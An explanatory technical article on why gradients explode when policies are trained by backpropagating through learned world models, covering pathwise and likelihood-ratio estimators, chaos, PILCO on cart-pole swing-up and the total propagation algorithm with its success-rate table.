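# Backpropagation through learned world models for policy optimisation, and why its gradients explode

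## Training a policy by differentiating through a model of its environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with behaviour over time. At each step, an agent, such as a robot's control program, reads the state s of its environment (joint angles and velocities, for instance) and picks an action a (a set of motor torques). The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward r, a number that scores the step. The policy π is the rule that turns states into actions. In current work it is nearly always a neural network with weights θ, and training changes θ to maximise the average return, where the return is the sum of the rewards over many steps.

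A world model is a learned function that predicts the next state, and usually the reward, from the current state and action. The policy can be trained on sequences of these predictions, called rollouts. Each rollout starts from a recorded state. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts what follows, and this repeats for H steps, where H is the rollout's horizon. Real tasks usually continue past the end of a rollout, so many methods add a critic, a second learned function that estimates the return still to come after the last step.

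*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes three uses of a world model in policy learning. The model can produce extra training data for an ordinary algorithm, supply imagined rollouts on which a policy and a critic learn together, or supply derivatives. The third use is possible because neural networks are differentiable. A small change to one of the policy's weights changes the predicted actions, which changes the predicted states and then the predicted return. Backpropagation computes the derivative of that return with respect to every weight at once. The method is in current use, often together with a critic. *SuperMimic* (2026) trains a whole-body controller for a humanoid robot by backpropagating through 32 imagined steps and uses a critic to estimate the return beyond them. The chain rule also applies to 300 or 3,000 steps, but the number that can be used in practice is limited by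 how the derivatives change as they are propagated backward.

### The pathwise gradient

Take first a world without randomness. The dynamics f and the policy alternate:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ),  aₜ = π(sₜ; θ)

and the return is J(θ) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ), with t running from 0 to H − 1. A change in θ alters the next state by two routes, through the state that the agent is already in and through the action it now takes:

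dsₜ₊₁/dθ = (∂f/∂s)(dsₜ/dθ) + (∂f/∂a)(daₜ/dθ)

The action in turn depends on θ directly and also through the state, because the policy reacts to what it sees:

daₜ/dθ = (∂π/∂s)(dsₜ/dθ) + ∂π/∂θ

Put the second line into the first and collect the terms in dsₜ/dθ:

dsₜ₊₁/dθ = Mₜ (dsₜ/dθ) + Bₜ,  where Mₜ = ∂f/∂s + (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂s) and Bₜ = (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂θ)

The matrix Mₜ is the closed-loop Jacobian. It holds the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, including the effect that passes through the policy's own reaction. The starting state does not depend on θ, so the recursion begins at zero, and the first few steps show the pattern:

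ds₁/dθ = B₀

ds₂/dθ = M₁B₀ + B₁

ds₃/dθ = M₂M₁B₀ + M₂B₁ + B₂

In general dsₜ/dθ is a sum over all earlier steps k, and the term for step k is Mₜ₋₁Mₜ₋₂⋯Mₖ₊₁Bₖ. The gradient of the return follows by weighting these sensitivities with the slopes of the reward:

dJ/dθ = Σ [(∂r/∂s)(dsₜ/dθ) + (∂r/∂a)(daₜ/dθ)]

The product of Jacobians is central to everything that follows. The effect of the first action on the state 50 steps after the start passes through 49 of them. Westenbroek, Levy and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *Enabling Efficient, Reliable Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Approximate Physics-Based Models*, derive the same expression for robots. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, find it in any system that applies one function repeatedly, such as a physics engine or an optimiser that trains another network.

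Computer programs usually run the recursion backwards, from the return to the start, which is called backpropagation through time. A forward sweep would have to carry a matrix with one column for every weight of the policy. As Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a survey of differentiable physics simulators, the forward sweep takes as many simulations as there are weights, while the backward sweep carries a single vector and takes the equivalent of a small fixed number of simulations, however many weights there are. The backward sweep uses more memory, because it needs the states of the rollout in reverse order. Both sweeps compute the same sum, so neither avoids the matrix product.

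The same recursion also works when the policy is random. Suppose the policy adds noise to its action, aₜ = μ(sₜ; θ) + σεₜ, with εₜ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If all the noise is drawn in advance and held fixed, the return is again a deterministic function of θ, and the recursion computes its derivative. The average of these derivatives over many draws is the pathwise gradient, also called the reparameterisation or first-order gradient. It is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average return as long as the functions involved are smooth enough. Jumps, such as those caused by hard contact, can break this condition.

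The method dates from around 1990, when Werbos described it in *Backpropagation Through Time* using a model network, an action network and a utility function. The two networks run forwards to produce a series of forecasts, then the derivatives of the utility are carried back from the last step to the first and used to adjust only the action network. Werbos required the functions to be continuous and differentiable, and conceded that the method could not account for noise in the process under control. Nguyen and Widrow, in *Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems*, also in 1990, trained a network to back a simulated trailer truck up to a loading dock. They first trained an emulator of the truck on random steering. Then they let a controller drive, measured the error at the dock using the truck's actual kinematics, and sent that error back through the emulator at every step of the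 run, because it could not pass through the truck itself. The controller and emulator had two layers each, so a run of K steps amounted to a network of 4K layers. Training took 16 lessons and about 20,000 runs, the earliest starting half a truck length away, and ended with a typical error of 3 per cent of a truck length sideways and 7 degrees in the trailer's angle. Jordan and Rumelhart (1991), in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*, described the same idea in terms of teaching. When an unknown system stands between actions and outcomes, a learned model of it lets a teacher who knows only the desired outcome correct the action. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber trained the model and controller at the same time, so that the model could focus on situations the controller actually meets, and warned that an imperfect model may give the controller a wrong gradient.

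### The likelihood-ratio gradient

A second estimator of the same quantity needs no derivative of the environment at all. Let p(τ; θ) be the probability of a whole rollout τ and R(τ) its return. Since the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p, the gradient of the average return is the average of R(τ) ∇ log p(τ; θ). The probability of a rollout is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not contain θ:

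∇J = E[ R(τ) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

The likelihood-ratio gradient is estimated by trying random actions, and following it raises the probability of those that came with a high return. It is also called REINFORCE, the score-function gradient or the zeroth-order gradient. It requires only a random policy whose probabilities are differentiable in θ, and a way to run the system and observe the return. The actions may be discrete and the environment a black box. The pathwise gradient, by contrast, requires a differentiable model, differentiable rewards, and noise that enters through a known differentiable function.

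Researchers usually accept those stricter conditions to reduce variance, the scatter of the estimate from one random draw to the next. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) describes the likelihood-ratio estimator as widely applicable but prone to high variance. In *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) compare estimators of the slope of the average cost with respect to the mean of x, where the cost is (x − k)² and x is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The pathwise estimate from one sample is 2(x − k), with variance 4 for every k. The likelihood-ratio estimate is (x − k)²(x − 1), with variance 30 for k = 0 and 495 for k = −3. The likelihood-ratio estimator doesn't use the derivative of the cost, only how the cost varies with the noise, so a large constant in the cost adds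 scatter without adding information. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average return, removes part of that scatter without adding bias.

Short rollouts increase the pathwise gradient's advantage over the likelihood-ratio gradient. The likelihood-ratio formula multiplies the whole return by the log-probability terms of all the actions, relevant or not, whereas the pathwise gradient includes only the routes by which a parameter affects the reward. Mohamed and colleagues cite a bound on the pathwise variance that depends on the square of the function's Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs) but not on the number of parameters.

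That bound also shows when the pathwise estimator's advantage ends. Keep the same normal x and replace the cost function with cos(kx), another test function from the same paper. For k = 0.5, a gentle wave, the pathwise variance is about 0.04 and the likelihood-ratio variance about 0.46. For k = 5, the figures are 12.5 and 0.5. The wave is steeper but no taller, and only the pathwise estimator depends on steepness. The true slope of the average has almost vanished, to about 0.00002, because the noise covers several crests and troughs at once. Each further step of a rollout can likewise make the function it computes steeper.

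### Fifty steps in two small systems

A simple example is a one-dimensional state that follows the rule s′ = 1.2s + a. If the policy ignores the state and plays a fixed list of actions, every closed-loop Jacobian equals 1.2, and the derivative of the state after 50 steps with respect to the starting state is 1.2⁵⁰, about 9,100. If the policy is instead a = −0.3s, each Jacobian is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, and the same derivative is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005. Whether the product grows therefore depends on both the environment and the policy, and this can change during training as the policy learns to stabilise the system.

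Westenbroek and colleagues build their method on this. They use a rough physical model to design a stabilising feedback controller, put it inside the policy, and then train the rest of the policy by gradient. On a small car and a four-legged robot, this needed only minutes of real-world data. The approach requires a model good enough to design the controller with. Feedback can also suppress too much. The figure of 0.005 means that a nudge to the starting state has almost no effect 50 steps later, so if a late reward depends on an early choice, strong feedback can erase the signal.

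Some systems lack stabilising feedback, and derivatives can explode even when the state stays bounded. The logistic map, s′ = 4s(1 − s), keeps s between 0 and 1 if it starts there. Its derivative at each step is 4 − 8s, which lies between −4 and 4 and is sometimes close to zero, so the size of a product of 50 such factors is not obvious. Substituting s = sin²φ gives 4s(1 − s) = 4 sin²φ cos²φ = sin²(2φ), so each step doubles the angle φ. After 50 steps, a small error in the angle has grown by a factor of 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, and the derivative of the final s with respect to the initial s is typically about as large.

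The Lyapunov exponent puts a number on this growth. It is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate:

λ = lim (1/T) ln ‖Mₜ₋₁ ⋯ M₁M₀‖,  as the number of steps t = T goes to infinity

For the linear system, the exponent is ln 1.2, or 0.18, without feedback and ln 0.9, or −0.11, with it. For the logistic map, it is ln 2, or 0.69, from almost every starting point. Metz and colleagues suggest the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian as a guide to the exponent (an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it leaves unchanged). This is exact when the Jacobian is constant, but when the Jacobians vary, examining them one at a time can give the wrong answer. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) has only zero eigenvalues, and so does the one with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), yet their product stretches one direction by a factor of 4.

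Chaos requires both a positive exponent and trajectories that stay within a bounded region. The linear system without feedback has a positive exponent, but its states grow without bound, so it is unstable and not chaotic. Its derivative is the same everywhere. Shifting the start by 0.001 shifts the state after 50 steps by 9.1, exactly as the derivative predicts, and the prediction also holds for a shift of 1. In the logistic map, trajectories separate but stay within a bounded range, so they fold back over one another, and the derivative swings between huge positive and huge negative values from one starting point to the next. The derivative is correct at each point, but it predicts the effect of a change only if that change is smaller than about 10⁻¹⁵.

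An optimiser usually needs the gradient of the average outcome with respect to a parameter. Suppose the starting state of the logistic map is drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0.3, with standard deviation 0.05 and its far tails cut off, and the parameter is the centre. The average state after 50 steps is 0.5, and moving the centre to 0.4 changes it negligibly, because the noise spreads the trajectories over the whole interval within about ten steps. The true gradient is therefore effectively zero, but each sample of the pathwise gradient is of the order of 10¹⁵, with either sign. Reducing the error of their average to 0.1 would take roughly 10³² samples. The likelihood-ratio estimator uses only the value of the final state, which lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is about 12 and some 15,000 samples are enough for the same error.

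### Large, noisy and wrong gradients

The phrase "exploding gradients" covers three problems that need different remedies. First, the gradient can be correct but very large. Second, the true gradient can be of ordinary size, but its sample estimates can vary so much that they obscure it. Third, the model's derivatives can differ from the environment's, so that even a perfectly computed gradient through the model is wrong for the environment.

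Large gradients slow learning even when nothing is random. An example is the linear system without feedback, with its 50 actions as the parameters and a reward of −½s² at every step for keeping the state near zero. The return is a concave quadratic function of the actions, with a single maximum. But an early action affects the late states thousands of times more strongly than the last action does, and the curvature scales with the square of that effect. The curvature exceeds 10⁸ in the steepest direction and is 1 along the last action. Plain gradient ascent diverges unless its step size is below about 10⁻⁸, which is so small that the last action hardly changes. Clipping, a common precaution that scales the gradient down to a fixed length, prevents the divergence but doesn't correct the mismatch in curvature between directions.

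A gradient can also become inaccurate in direction without ever becoming large. Shu and colleagues simulated a chain of masses and springs and computed the derivative of a loss with respect to the spring stiffnesses in both double and single precision. The accumulated sensitivity varied by only a factor of fifteen over some 300 steps, but the cosine between the two gradients fell to 0.79 at 80 steps and 0.48 at 320. The loss differed by at most about two parts in ten thousand. Almost all of the disagreement between the gradients came from rounding in the simulated states. Monitoring only the gradient norm would not have revealed the problem, and 80 steps is not a long horizon in robotics.

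Noisier gradients require more samples. The error of an average over N independent samples shrinks with the square root of N, so if the spread of the samples grows by some factor, N must grow by the square of that factor to keep the error the same. Suppose the spread grows by a factor of only 1.1 per step while the true gradient stays about the same size. After 100 steps the spread has grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, about 13,800, and the number of samples needed has grown by a factor of about 1.9 × 10⁸. If 100 rollouts were enough at the start, 19 billion would now be needed. If the spread follows the typical derivative, the number of samples needed grows by a factor of e^(2λH), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent and H is the horizon, and no plausible increase in computing power can keep up with that growth as the horizon lengthens.

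Chaos is sufficient for this kind of noise but not necessary. Suppose the starting state in the unstable linear system is uniform between −1 and 1, all the actions are zero, and only the final state is rewarded, again with −½s². By symmetry, the average derivative with respect to the first action is zero, but the individual samples have a standard deviation of about 4 × 10⁷. Westenbroek and colleagues use a close variant of this example to show that the variance grows exponentially with the horizon. The likelihood-ratio estimator doesn't help here, because it multiplies by the return, and the returns run into the tens of millions. It helped with the logistic map only because outcomes there stay within bounds. Outcomes are also bounded in many physical tasks, since a robot that falls over ends up on the floor, but one has to check that this holds.

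Recent work on humanoid robots finds that gradients vary widely between samples even at modest horizons. *∇PO* (2026) compares gradients through an exact physics engine with gradients through a learned world model, for the same policy and the same 32-step window. In both, the norms of the per-sample gradients have a right tail that reaches about a thousand times the typical value. This happens in the learned model even though its Jacobians are bounded and it has no contact solver to differentiate through. Bounding each factor evidently does not prevent a few products from becoming very large. *Myodyssey* (2026), which trains a body driven by simulated muscles, also over 32 steps, reports that a few imagined trajectories can dominate the gradient. It therefore limits the gradient through each sample's imagined state to ten times the median norm of the batch. This keeps one rollout from dominating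 the average but introduces a bias, because the clipped average is no longer the gradient of the average return.

More samples do not help when the model's derivatives are wrong. A world model learns to predict the next state, and a small prediction error can come with a large error in the derivative. For example, if a model adds the ripple 0.001 sin(1000s) to the linear dynamics, its derivative varies between 0.2 and 2.2 when it should be 1.2 everywhere. Its predictions are never off by more than 0.001, so it would still pass a test of predictive accuracy.

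Smaller errors compound over many steps. If the environment's factor is 1.2 and the model's is 1.22, an error of less than 2 per cent, the model's derivative after 50 steps is about 20,800, while the true value is 9,100. Westenbroek and colleagues write the total error as a sum in which each local error is multiplied by the product of the environment's Jacobians over the steps that follow it. In an unstable system, a poor model's errors therefore grow in both the states and the derivatives. With the feedback a = −0.3s, the model's derivative is 0.015 and the true value is 0.005. The relative error is larger than before, but both derivatives are so small that it hardly affects the gradient.

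The policy can also make matters worse by moving into states where the model is least accurate. Gradient ascent increases the predicted return, and *World Models* notes that where the model is inaccurate this can lead to behaviour that works only inside the model. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) reports a related problem when the optimiser adjusts a sequence of actions directly, without a policy. It finds that in high-dimensional learned state spaces, the derivatives with respect to the state can be brittle or adversarial, so the optimiser exploits quirks of the Jacobian instead of finding physically sensible moves. The derivatives with respect to the actions behave more reasonably, so the planner keeps those and discards the state derivatives. This also removes the long matrix product, but the planner then has to treat the intermediate states as separate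 variables and push them towards agreement with the model, and its solutions satisfy the learned dynamics only approximately.

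## Cart-pole swing-up with a Gaussian-process model

In the cart-pole swing-up task, a pendulum hangs from a cart on a track, and a controller that can only push the cart left or right has to swing the pendulum up and balance it upside down. The state consists of four variables, which are the cart's position, the pendulum's angle and their velocities. Researchers made one of the clearest measurements of exploding pathwise gradients in a learned model on this task, while trying to understand an algorithm that did not have this problem.

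That algorithm is PILCO (Probabilistic Inference for Learning Control). Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) used it to learn the swing-up on a real cart-pole from 17.5 seconds of experience. Earlier methods that learned the task from scratch needed at least ten times as much.

### How PILCO differentiates a predicted distribution

PILCO starts with a short run of random actions. It fits a model to the recorded data, optimises the policy entirely inside the model, runs the new policy once on the real system, adds the new data and repeats. The model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. PILCO fits one process to each state variable. The input x is the current state and action, and the output is the change in that variable over one time step. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of bell curves,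 one centred on each recorded input xᵢ. In one dimension each has the form

k(x, xᵢ) = α² exp(−(x − xᵢ)²/(2ℓ²))

where the length-scale ℓ sets the width of the bell. The process also predicts a variance, which is small near the data and grows away from it.

Deisenroth and Rasmussen considered this variance essential. When they kept only the mean prediction, PILCO failed to learn a simulated swing-up. The early data contained no states near the upright position, so the model's predictions there were nearly arbitrary, and the optimiser treated them as certain.

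Predicting several steps ahead is harder, because after one step the state is already uncertain. PILCO describes the state at each step by a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. A Gaussian that passes through a nonlinear function no longer has a Gaussian shape. For the bell curves above, however, the mean and covariance of the output have exact formulas. PILCO computes them and replaces the true output distribution with the Gaussian that has the same two moments, a step known as moment matching. If Δ is the predicted change in the state, the update is

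μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + E[Δ]

Σₜ₊₁ = Σₜ + Var[Δ] + Cov[sₜ, Δ] + Cov[Δ, sₜ]

PILCO minimises the cost 1 − exp(−‖s − s*‖²/σ²), which is near 0 close to the target state s* and near 1 far from it. The average of this cost over a Gaussian distribution of states also has an exact formula, so PILCO can compute the total expected cost from the policy's parameters without random sampling.

The gradient follows the recursion of the previous section, with the pair zₜ = (μₜ, Σₜ) in place of the state:

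dzₜ₊₁/dθ = (∂zₜ₊₁/∂zₜ)(dzₜ/dθ) + ∂zₜ₊₁/∂θ

The product of Jacobians is still there, but its factors are now derivatives of averages. In one dimension, averaging a bell curve of width ℓ over a Gaussian input with mean μ and variance v gives

E[k(x, xᵢ)] = α² · ℓ/√(ℓ² + v) · exp(−(μ − xᵢ)²/(2(ℓ² + v)))

The result is a lower and wider bell. If v = 3ℓ², the bell is twice as wide and half as high, and its steepest slope is a quarter of the original. Uncertainty about the state therefore flattens the function that the gradient passes through. This helps when the function rises and falls within the spread of the state, as the logistic map does, but not when the system is simply unstable. In the linear system s′ = 1.2s, the derivative of the mean still grows by a factor of 1.2 per step.

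The same algorithm learned to swing up a double pendulum in 60 to 90 seconds of experience, and to balance a simulated unicycle with 12 state variables in about 30 seconds. It is limited by its dependence on exact formulas, which require the model, the policy and the cost to each have computable moments for a Gaussian input. This rules out neural-network models. The method also treats the model's uncertainty as independent noise at every step, although an error in the model's estimate of the pendulum's weight would stay the same throughout a rollout.

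### Particles predicted better but trained worse

The obvious alternative is to simulate a set of sample states, called particles. Each particle moves to a state drawn at random from the model's prediction, and the average cost over the particles estimates the expected cost. This works with any model, and the particles can represent a state distribution of any shape.

McHutchon (2014), in *Nonlinear Modelling and Control using Gaussian Processes*, compared particle and moment-matching predictions for a pendulum released close to upright. Some releases fall left and others right, so the distribution of angles splits in two. The particles followed the split, but the matched Gaussian, which has only one peak, soon spread far beyond the range of the real angles. PILCO can learn despite such errors because a successful policy prevents the split by keeping the pendulum upright, or at least making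 it always go the same way.

In training, the ranking reversed, and moment matching worked better than particles. McHutchon fixed the random numbers, so that the same policy always gave the same particles, and plotted the predicted cost along the direction of steepest descent for a balancing task. With moment matching, the curve was smooth. With 1,000 particles and only 20 steps, it was jagged, with many local minima, and gradient descent stopped early. Shorter rollouts gave smoother curves.

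McHutchon concluded that the jaggedness made gradient descent unworkable with particles, and said that its causes were not fully understood. The central mechanism described in the thesis is that an altered policy acts on an already altered state, so a small change grows with every step. McHutchon also pointed to the point of no return in balancing tasks, where a particle that just fails to recover scores much worse than one that just succeeds.

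In *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network that has a probability distribution over its weights. Plain pathwise gradients also failed on the swing-up there, but the failure was hard to interpret because they had changed both the model and the method of prediction.

### The curse of chaos

In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) kept PILCO's Gaussian-process model and changed only how they used it to predict and differentiate. They then took a policy for the nonlinear cart-pole task and moved its parameters along one random direction. At each point they simulated 1,000 particles with the same random seed and recorded the average cost, the pathwise gradient along that direction, and the spread of the gradient across particles.

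The pathwise gradient was accurate at one end of the line. Further along, its variance rose abruptly, and at the other end the variance was about 4 × 10⁵ times larger than at the first. Matching the accuracy that 1,000 particles gave at the first end would take about 4 × 10⁸ particles there. Parmas and colleagues call this "the curse of chaos" and expected an optimiser in that region to perform little more than a random walk. Both ends used the same learned model and number of steps, so only the policy caused the difference.

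They also plotted how the remaining cost depends on where a particle lands after its first step, with the velocities held fixed. At the accurate end, the surface was smooth over the region where the particles land. At the other end, it was so rugged that the slopes at neighbouring points were unrelated. A pathwise estimator averages those slopes, whereas a likelihood-ratio estimator uses only the cost values, which are bounded because the cost of each step is at most 1.

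With the seed fixed, the pathwise gradient is the exact derivative of the plotted cost curve. The curve looked smooth because its roughness is too fine to see, but the roughness is steep enough to dominate the derivative, like the small ripple in the previous section. It was still unclear whether the roughness is present in the real objective, which is the average over infinitely many particles, or only in the finite sample.

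Parmas and colleagues estimated the slope in two independent ways. They moved the parameters far enough for the fine roughness to become negligible and divided the change in cost by the distance. They also computed likelihood-ratio gradients at the original parameters. The two estimates agreed, as they should if the true objective is smooth.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect this. The model adds Gaussian noise at every step, so the probability of any given rollout varies smoothly with θ. The expected cost averages a bounded quantity over those probabilities, so it has a derivative everywhere as long as the noise does not vanish. That derivative could still be too large to be useful, and the experiment settled that point for one task and one direction in a space of about 250 parameters.

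Given this finding, McHutchon's local minima can be read as one effect of particles whose paths diverge. With a fixed seed, the divergence creates many tiny dips in the objective. If the optimiser draws new random numbers for each gradient, the same divergence creates variance in the gradient estimates. A better search method might escape a dip, but a noisy gradient needs either far more samples or a different estimator.

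### Resampling, and likelihood ratios from the model's own noise

Gaussian resampling, which McHutchon had suggested and Gal and colleagues had used, imitates moment matching with particles. After each step, it computes the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the cloud and replaces every particle with a new one,

s′ = μ̂ + Lz

where z is standard normal noise and L is a triangular matrix with LLᵀ = Σ̂. All influence of earlier states on later ones must now pass through μ̂ and L. This changes the order of the arithmetic. A plain particle multiplies its own slopes over the whole rollout, and the average comes at the end, whereas resampling averages over the cloud at every step, before the next multiplication.

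An example shows how much the order matters. Suppose the dynamics are s′ = sin(10s) and the particles have a standard deviation of 0.3. Individual slopes then have a standard deviation of about 7, while the slope of the average is at most 0.11. Along a single particle's path, the derivative typically grows about fivefold per step, or by a factor of roughly 10²¹ over 30 steps. The average slope of 300 particles has an error of about 0.4, and factors that small shrink when multiplied together. Parmas and colleagues found that both the objective and its gradient were smooth under resampling, even with a fixed seed. However, resampling restores the single-peaked Gaussian that particles were meant to avoid, and breaks the link between a particle's past and its future.

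Their own estimators keep the particles as they are. The likelihood-ratio gradient of the previous section needed a random policy, but PILCO's policy is deterministic. Parmas and colleagues use the model's noise instead. Given sₜ, the next state has a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance depend on the action and hence on θ, so the gradient of the expected cost is

∇J = E[ Σ ∇ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ; θ) (Gₜ₊₁ − bₜ₊₁) ]

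Here Gₜ₊₁ is the cost from step t + 1 to the end, and b is a baseline. The formula differentiates the model over one step at a time and never multiplies Jacobians across steps.

Batch importance weighting gets more out of each simulated particle. The state that particle j reaches at step t + 1 could also have come from particle i, with a different probability. One can therefore use its cost to estimate the gradient for particle i too, with the weight

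(dp(sⱼ,ₜ₊₁ | sᵢ,ₜ; θ)/dθ) / Σₖ p(sⱼ,ₜ₊₁ | sₖ,ₜ)

300 particles give 90,000 pairs at each step. The baseline for each particle is a weighted average of the other particles' costs. Fully unbiased baselines would require a separate baseline for every pair, so Parmas and colleagues use one per particle and accept a small bias. The weighting reduced the variance considerably in their tests.

These estimators are defined only when there is noise. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the derivative of log p with respect to μ is (s − μ)/σ², which has a standard deviation of 1/σ. The smaller the noise at a step, the more the estimator magnifies variation in the cost from other sources, such as the starting state or later steps.

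### Total propagation

Since pathwise gradients are better over short stretches and likelihood ratios over long ones, a natural idea is to average them. Suppose two independent, unbiased estimates have variances σ²_LR and σ²_RP, where LR stands for likelihood ratio and RP for reparameterisation, the other name for pathwise. If the first gets weight k and the second 1 − k, the average has variance k²σ²_LR + (1 − k)²σ²_RP. This is smallest when

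k = σ_LR⁻² / (σ_LR⁻² + σ_RP⁻²) = σ²_RP / (σ²_LR + σ²_RP)

This is inverse-variance weighting. With variances of 1 and 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the average has a variance of 0.8, lower than that of either estimate. If one variance is a million times the other, the average has a variance only about one part in a million lower than that of the better estimate. Combining two whole-rollout gradients would therefore gain almost nothing in the chaotic region.

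The total propagation algorithm applies the weighting at every step of the backward pass instead. It first simulates all the particles forwards. Let ζₜ be the mean and standard deviation of the Gaussian from which the model drew a particle's state sₜ, and let gₜ be the estimated derivative of the remaining cost with respect to ζₜ. Both g and the accumulated cost G start at zero beyond the last step. The algorithm then works backwards, and at each step t it does the following:

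1. It adds the current cost to each particle's total: Gₜ = Gₜ₊₁ + cₜ.
2. It computes a pathwise estimate by carrying the gradient from the following step back through one step of the model, including the policy's reaction: g_RP = (gₜ₊₁ dζₜ₊₁/dsₜ + dcₜ/dsₜ) dsₜ/dζₜ.
3. It computes a likelihood-ratio estimate from the total cost: g_LR = (Gₜ − bₜ) d log p(sₜ)/dζₜ.
4. It multiplies both by (dζₜ/daₜ₋₁)(daₜ₋₁/dθ), which turns them into gradients for the policy's parameters, and measures the variance of each across the particles, summed over all parameters.
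5. It computes k from the two variances and adds the weighted average of the two policy gradients to the running total.
6. It passes gₜ = k g_LR + (1 − k) g_RP back to step t − 1.

The last item distinguishes the algorithm from a plain average. Because the gradient passed backwards is already a mixture, a purely pathwise derivative that has crossed n steps is weighted by the product of n factors of the form 1 − k. If k is 0.9 at each of ten steps, its weight is 10⁻¹⁰. Shorter pathwise stretches, which end in a likelihood-ratio estimate, keep more weight. A single backward pass thus covers pathwise stretches of every length, with weights that adapt to how noisy the gradient has become.

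The formula for k assumes independent estimates with known variances, but here both the estimates and their variances come from the same particles. The formula still helped in practice. In the chaotic region, the full pathwise gradient had more than a million times the variance of the likelihood-ratio estimators. With 250 particles or fewer, total propagation had 10 to 50 per cent less variance than the weighted likelihood ratio. Nearly all of the reduction in variance over pathwise gradients therefore comes from the likelihood ratio, and the short pathwise stretches add a modest further improvement.

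### Success rates

Parmas and colleagues tested how much of this matters for learning. Each simulated cart-pole run had one random trial followed by 15 with a learned policy, and every trial lasted 3 seconds at 10 steps per second. Between trials, the particle methods took 600 optimisation steps with 300 particles. The base measurement noise had a standard deviation of 1 cm for the cart's position and 1 degree for the pendulum's angle, with matching values for the velocities. They multiplied the variance of this noise by a factor k.

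The experiments used two cost functions. The angle cost depends on the raw angle, so only one direction of swing counts as correct. The tip cost, from the original PILCO work, depends on the distance of the pendulum's tip from its balanced position, so the pendulum can swing up from either side. In a separate task, a linear policy had to balance a simulated unicycle for 2 seconds. The table gives the percentage of 100 repetitions in which the final trial succeeded.

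| Task | Noise multiplier k | PILCO | Pathwise | Pathwise, fixed seed | Gaussian resampling | Resampling, fixed seed | Likelihood ratio | Total propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing-up, angle cost | 0.01 | 88 | 69 | 24 | 63 | 74 | 57 | 82 |
| Swing-up, angle cost | 1 | 79 | 74 | 23 | 89 | 71 | 96 | 99 |
| Swing-up, angle cost | 4 | 70 | 58 | 8 | 62 | 41 | 94 | 95 |
| Swing-up, angle cost | 9 | 37 | 44 | 4 | 34 | 25 | 86 | 83 |
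| Swing-up, angle cost | 16 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 45 | 40 |
| Swing-up, tip cost | 0.01 | 92 | 44 | 20 | 47 | 78 | 36 | 54 |
| Swing-up, tip cost | 1 | 73 | 15 | 8 | 68 | 50 | 28 | 48 |
| Unicycle | low | 91 | 80 | 39 | 96 | 63 | 47 | 94 |

With 100 repetitions, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points, so gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance. Total propagation's advantage at moderate and high noise is far larger. At k = 9, it succeeded in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 37 per cent for PILCO.

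Parmas and colleagues think PILCO's decline most likely comes from errors that accumulate in moment matching. McHutchon had shown that noise also damages PILCO's model, because PILCO trains the Gaussian process on noisy measurements as if they were true states. That cannot explain the gap between PILCO and total propagation, because both used the same kind of model trained in the same way. It may well explain why every method did badly at k = 16.

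Plain pathwise gradients did much better than the landscape experiment would suggest. They solved the unicycle task in 80 per cent of runs, compared with 47 per cent for the likelihood ratio, and the swing-up with the angle cost in about 70 per cent of runs at the two lowest noise levels. Training can evidently succeed even if the variance is hundreds of thousands of times too large at one point in parameter space, perhaps because many runs pass through regions where the gradient is usable. The optimiser also limited the damage by dividing each gradient by an estimate of its size that included its sampling noise, so an exploded gradient moved the parameters at random but not far.

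Fixing the seed made pathwise gradients worse in every row, the clearest evidence of McHutchon's local minima. With a fixed seed, the jagged surface stays the same and the optimiser can get stuck in a local minimum, whereas fresh random numbers keep moving the minima.

At low noise, the likelihood ratio performed worse, for the reason given above, and so did total propagation, though its decline was less steep. Parmas and colleagues found they could treat the model's noise as a setting of the algorithm. Increasing the model's noise variance a hundredfold raised total propagation from 82 to 96 per cent at k = 0.01 with the angle cost. The policy then trains in a noisier world than the real one, which did no harm in this task but might in one that demands precision.

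When Parmas and colleagues ignored the model's uncertainty and kept only its ordinary noise, total propagation still succeeded in 93 per cent of runs at k = 1. This seems to conflict with the original account of PILCO, in which Deisenroth and Rasmussen found that learning failed without uncertainty, but they had removed all randomness from the model. Parmas and colleagues tentatively suggest that learning still works because the Gaussian process predicts no change in the state far from its data, whatever the action. A policy can therefore only make progress by staying where the model has data.

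### Why PILCO won on the tip cost

Moment matching did much better on the tip cost, with 92 per cent against 54 per cent at the lowest noise. Particles can split between swinging up on one side and on the other, and the optimiser then has to improve two incompatible plans at once. A single Gaussian spread over both routes scores badly, which pushes the policy towards one of them. If this explanation is right, the Gaussian makes the objective easier to optimise as well as controlling the gradient.

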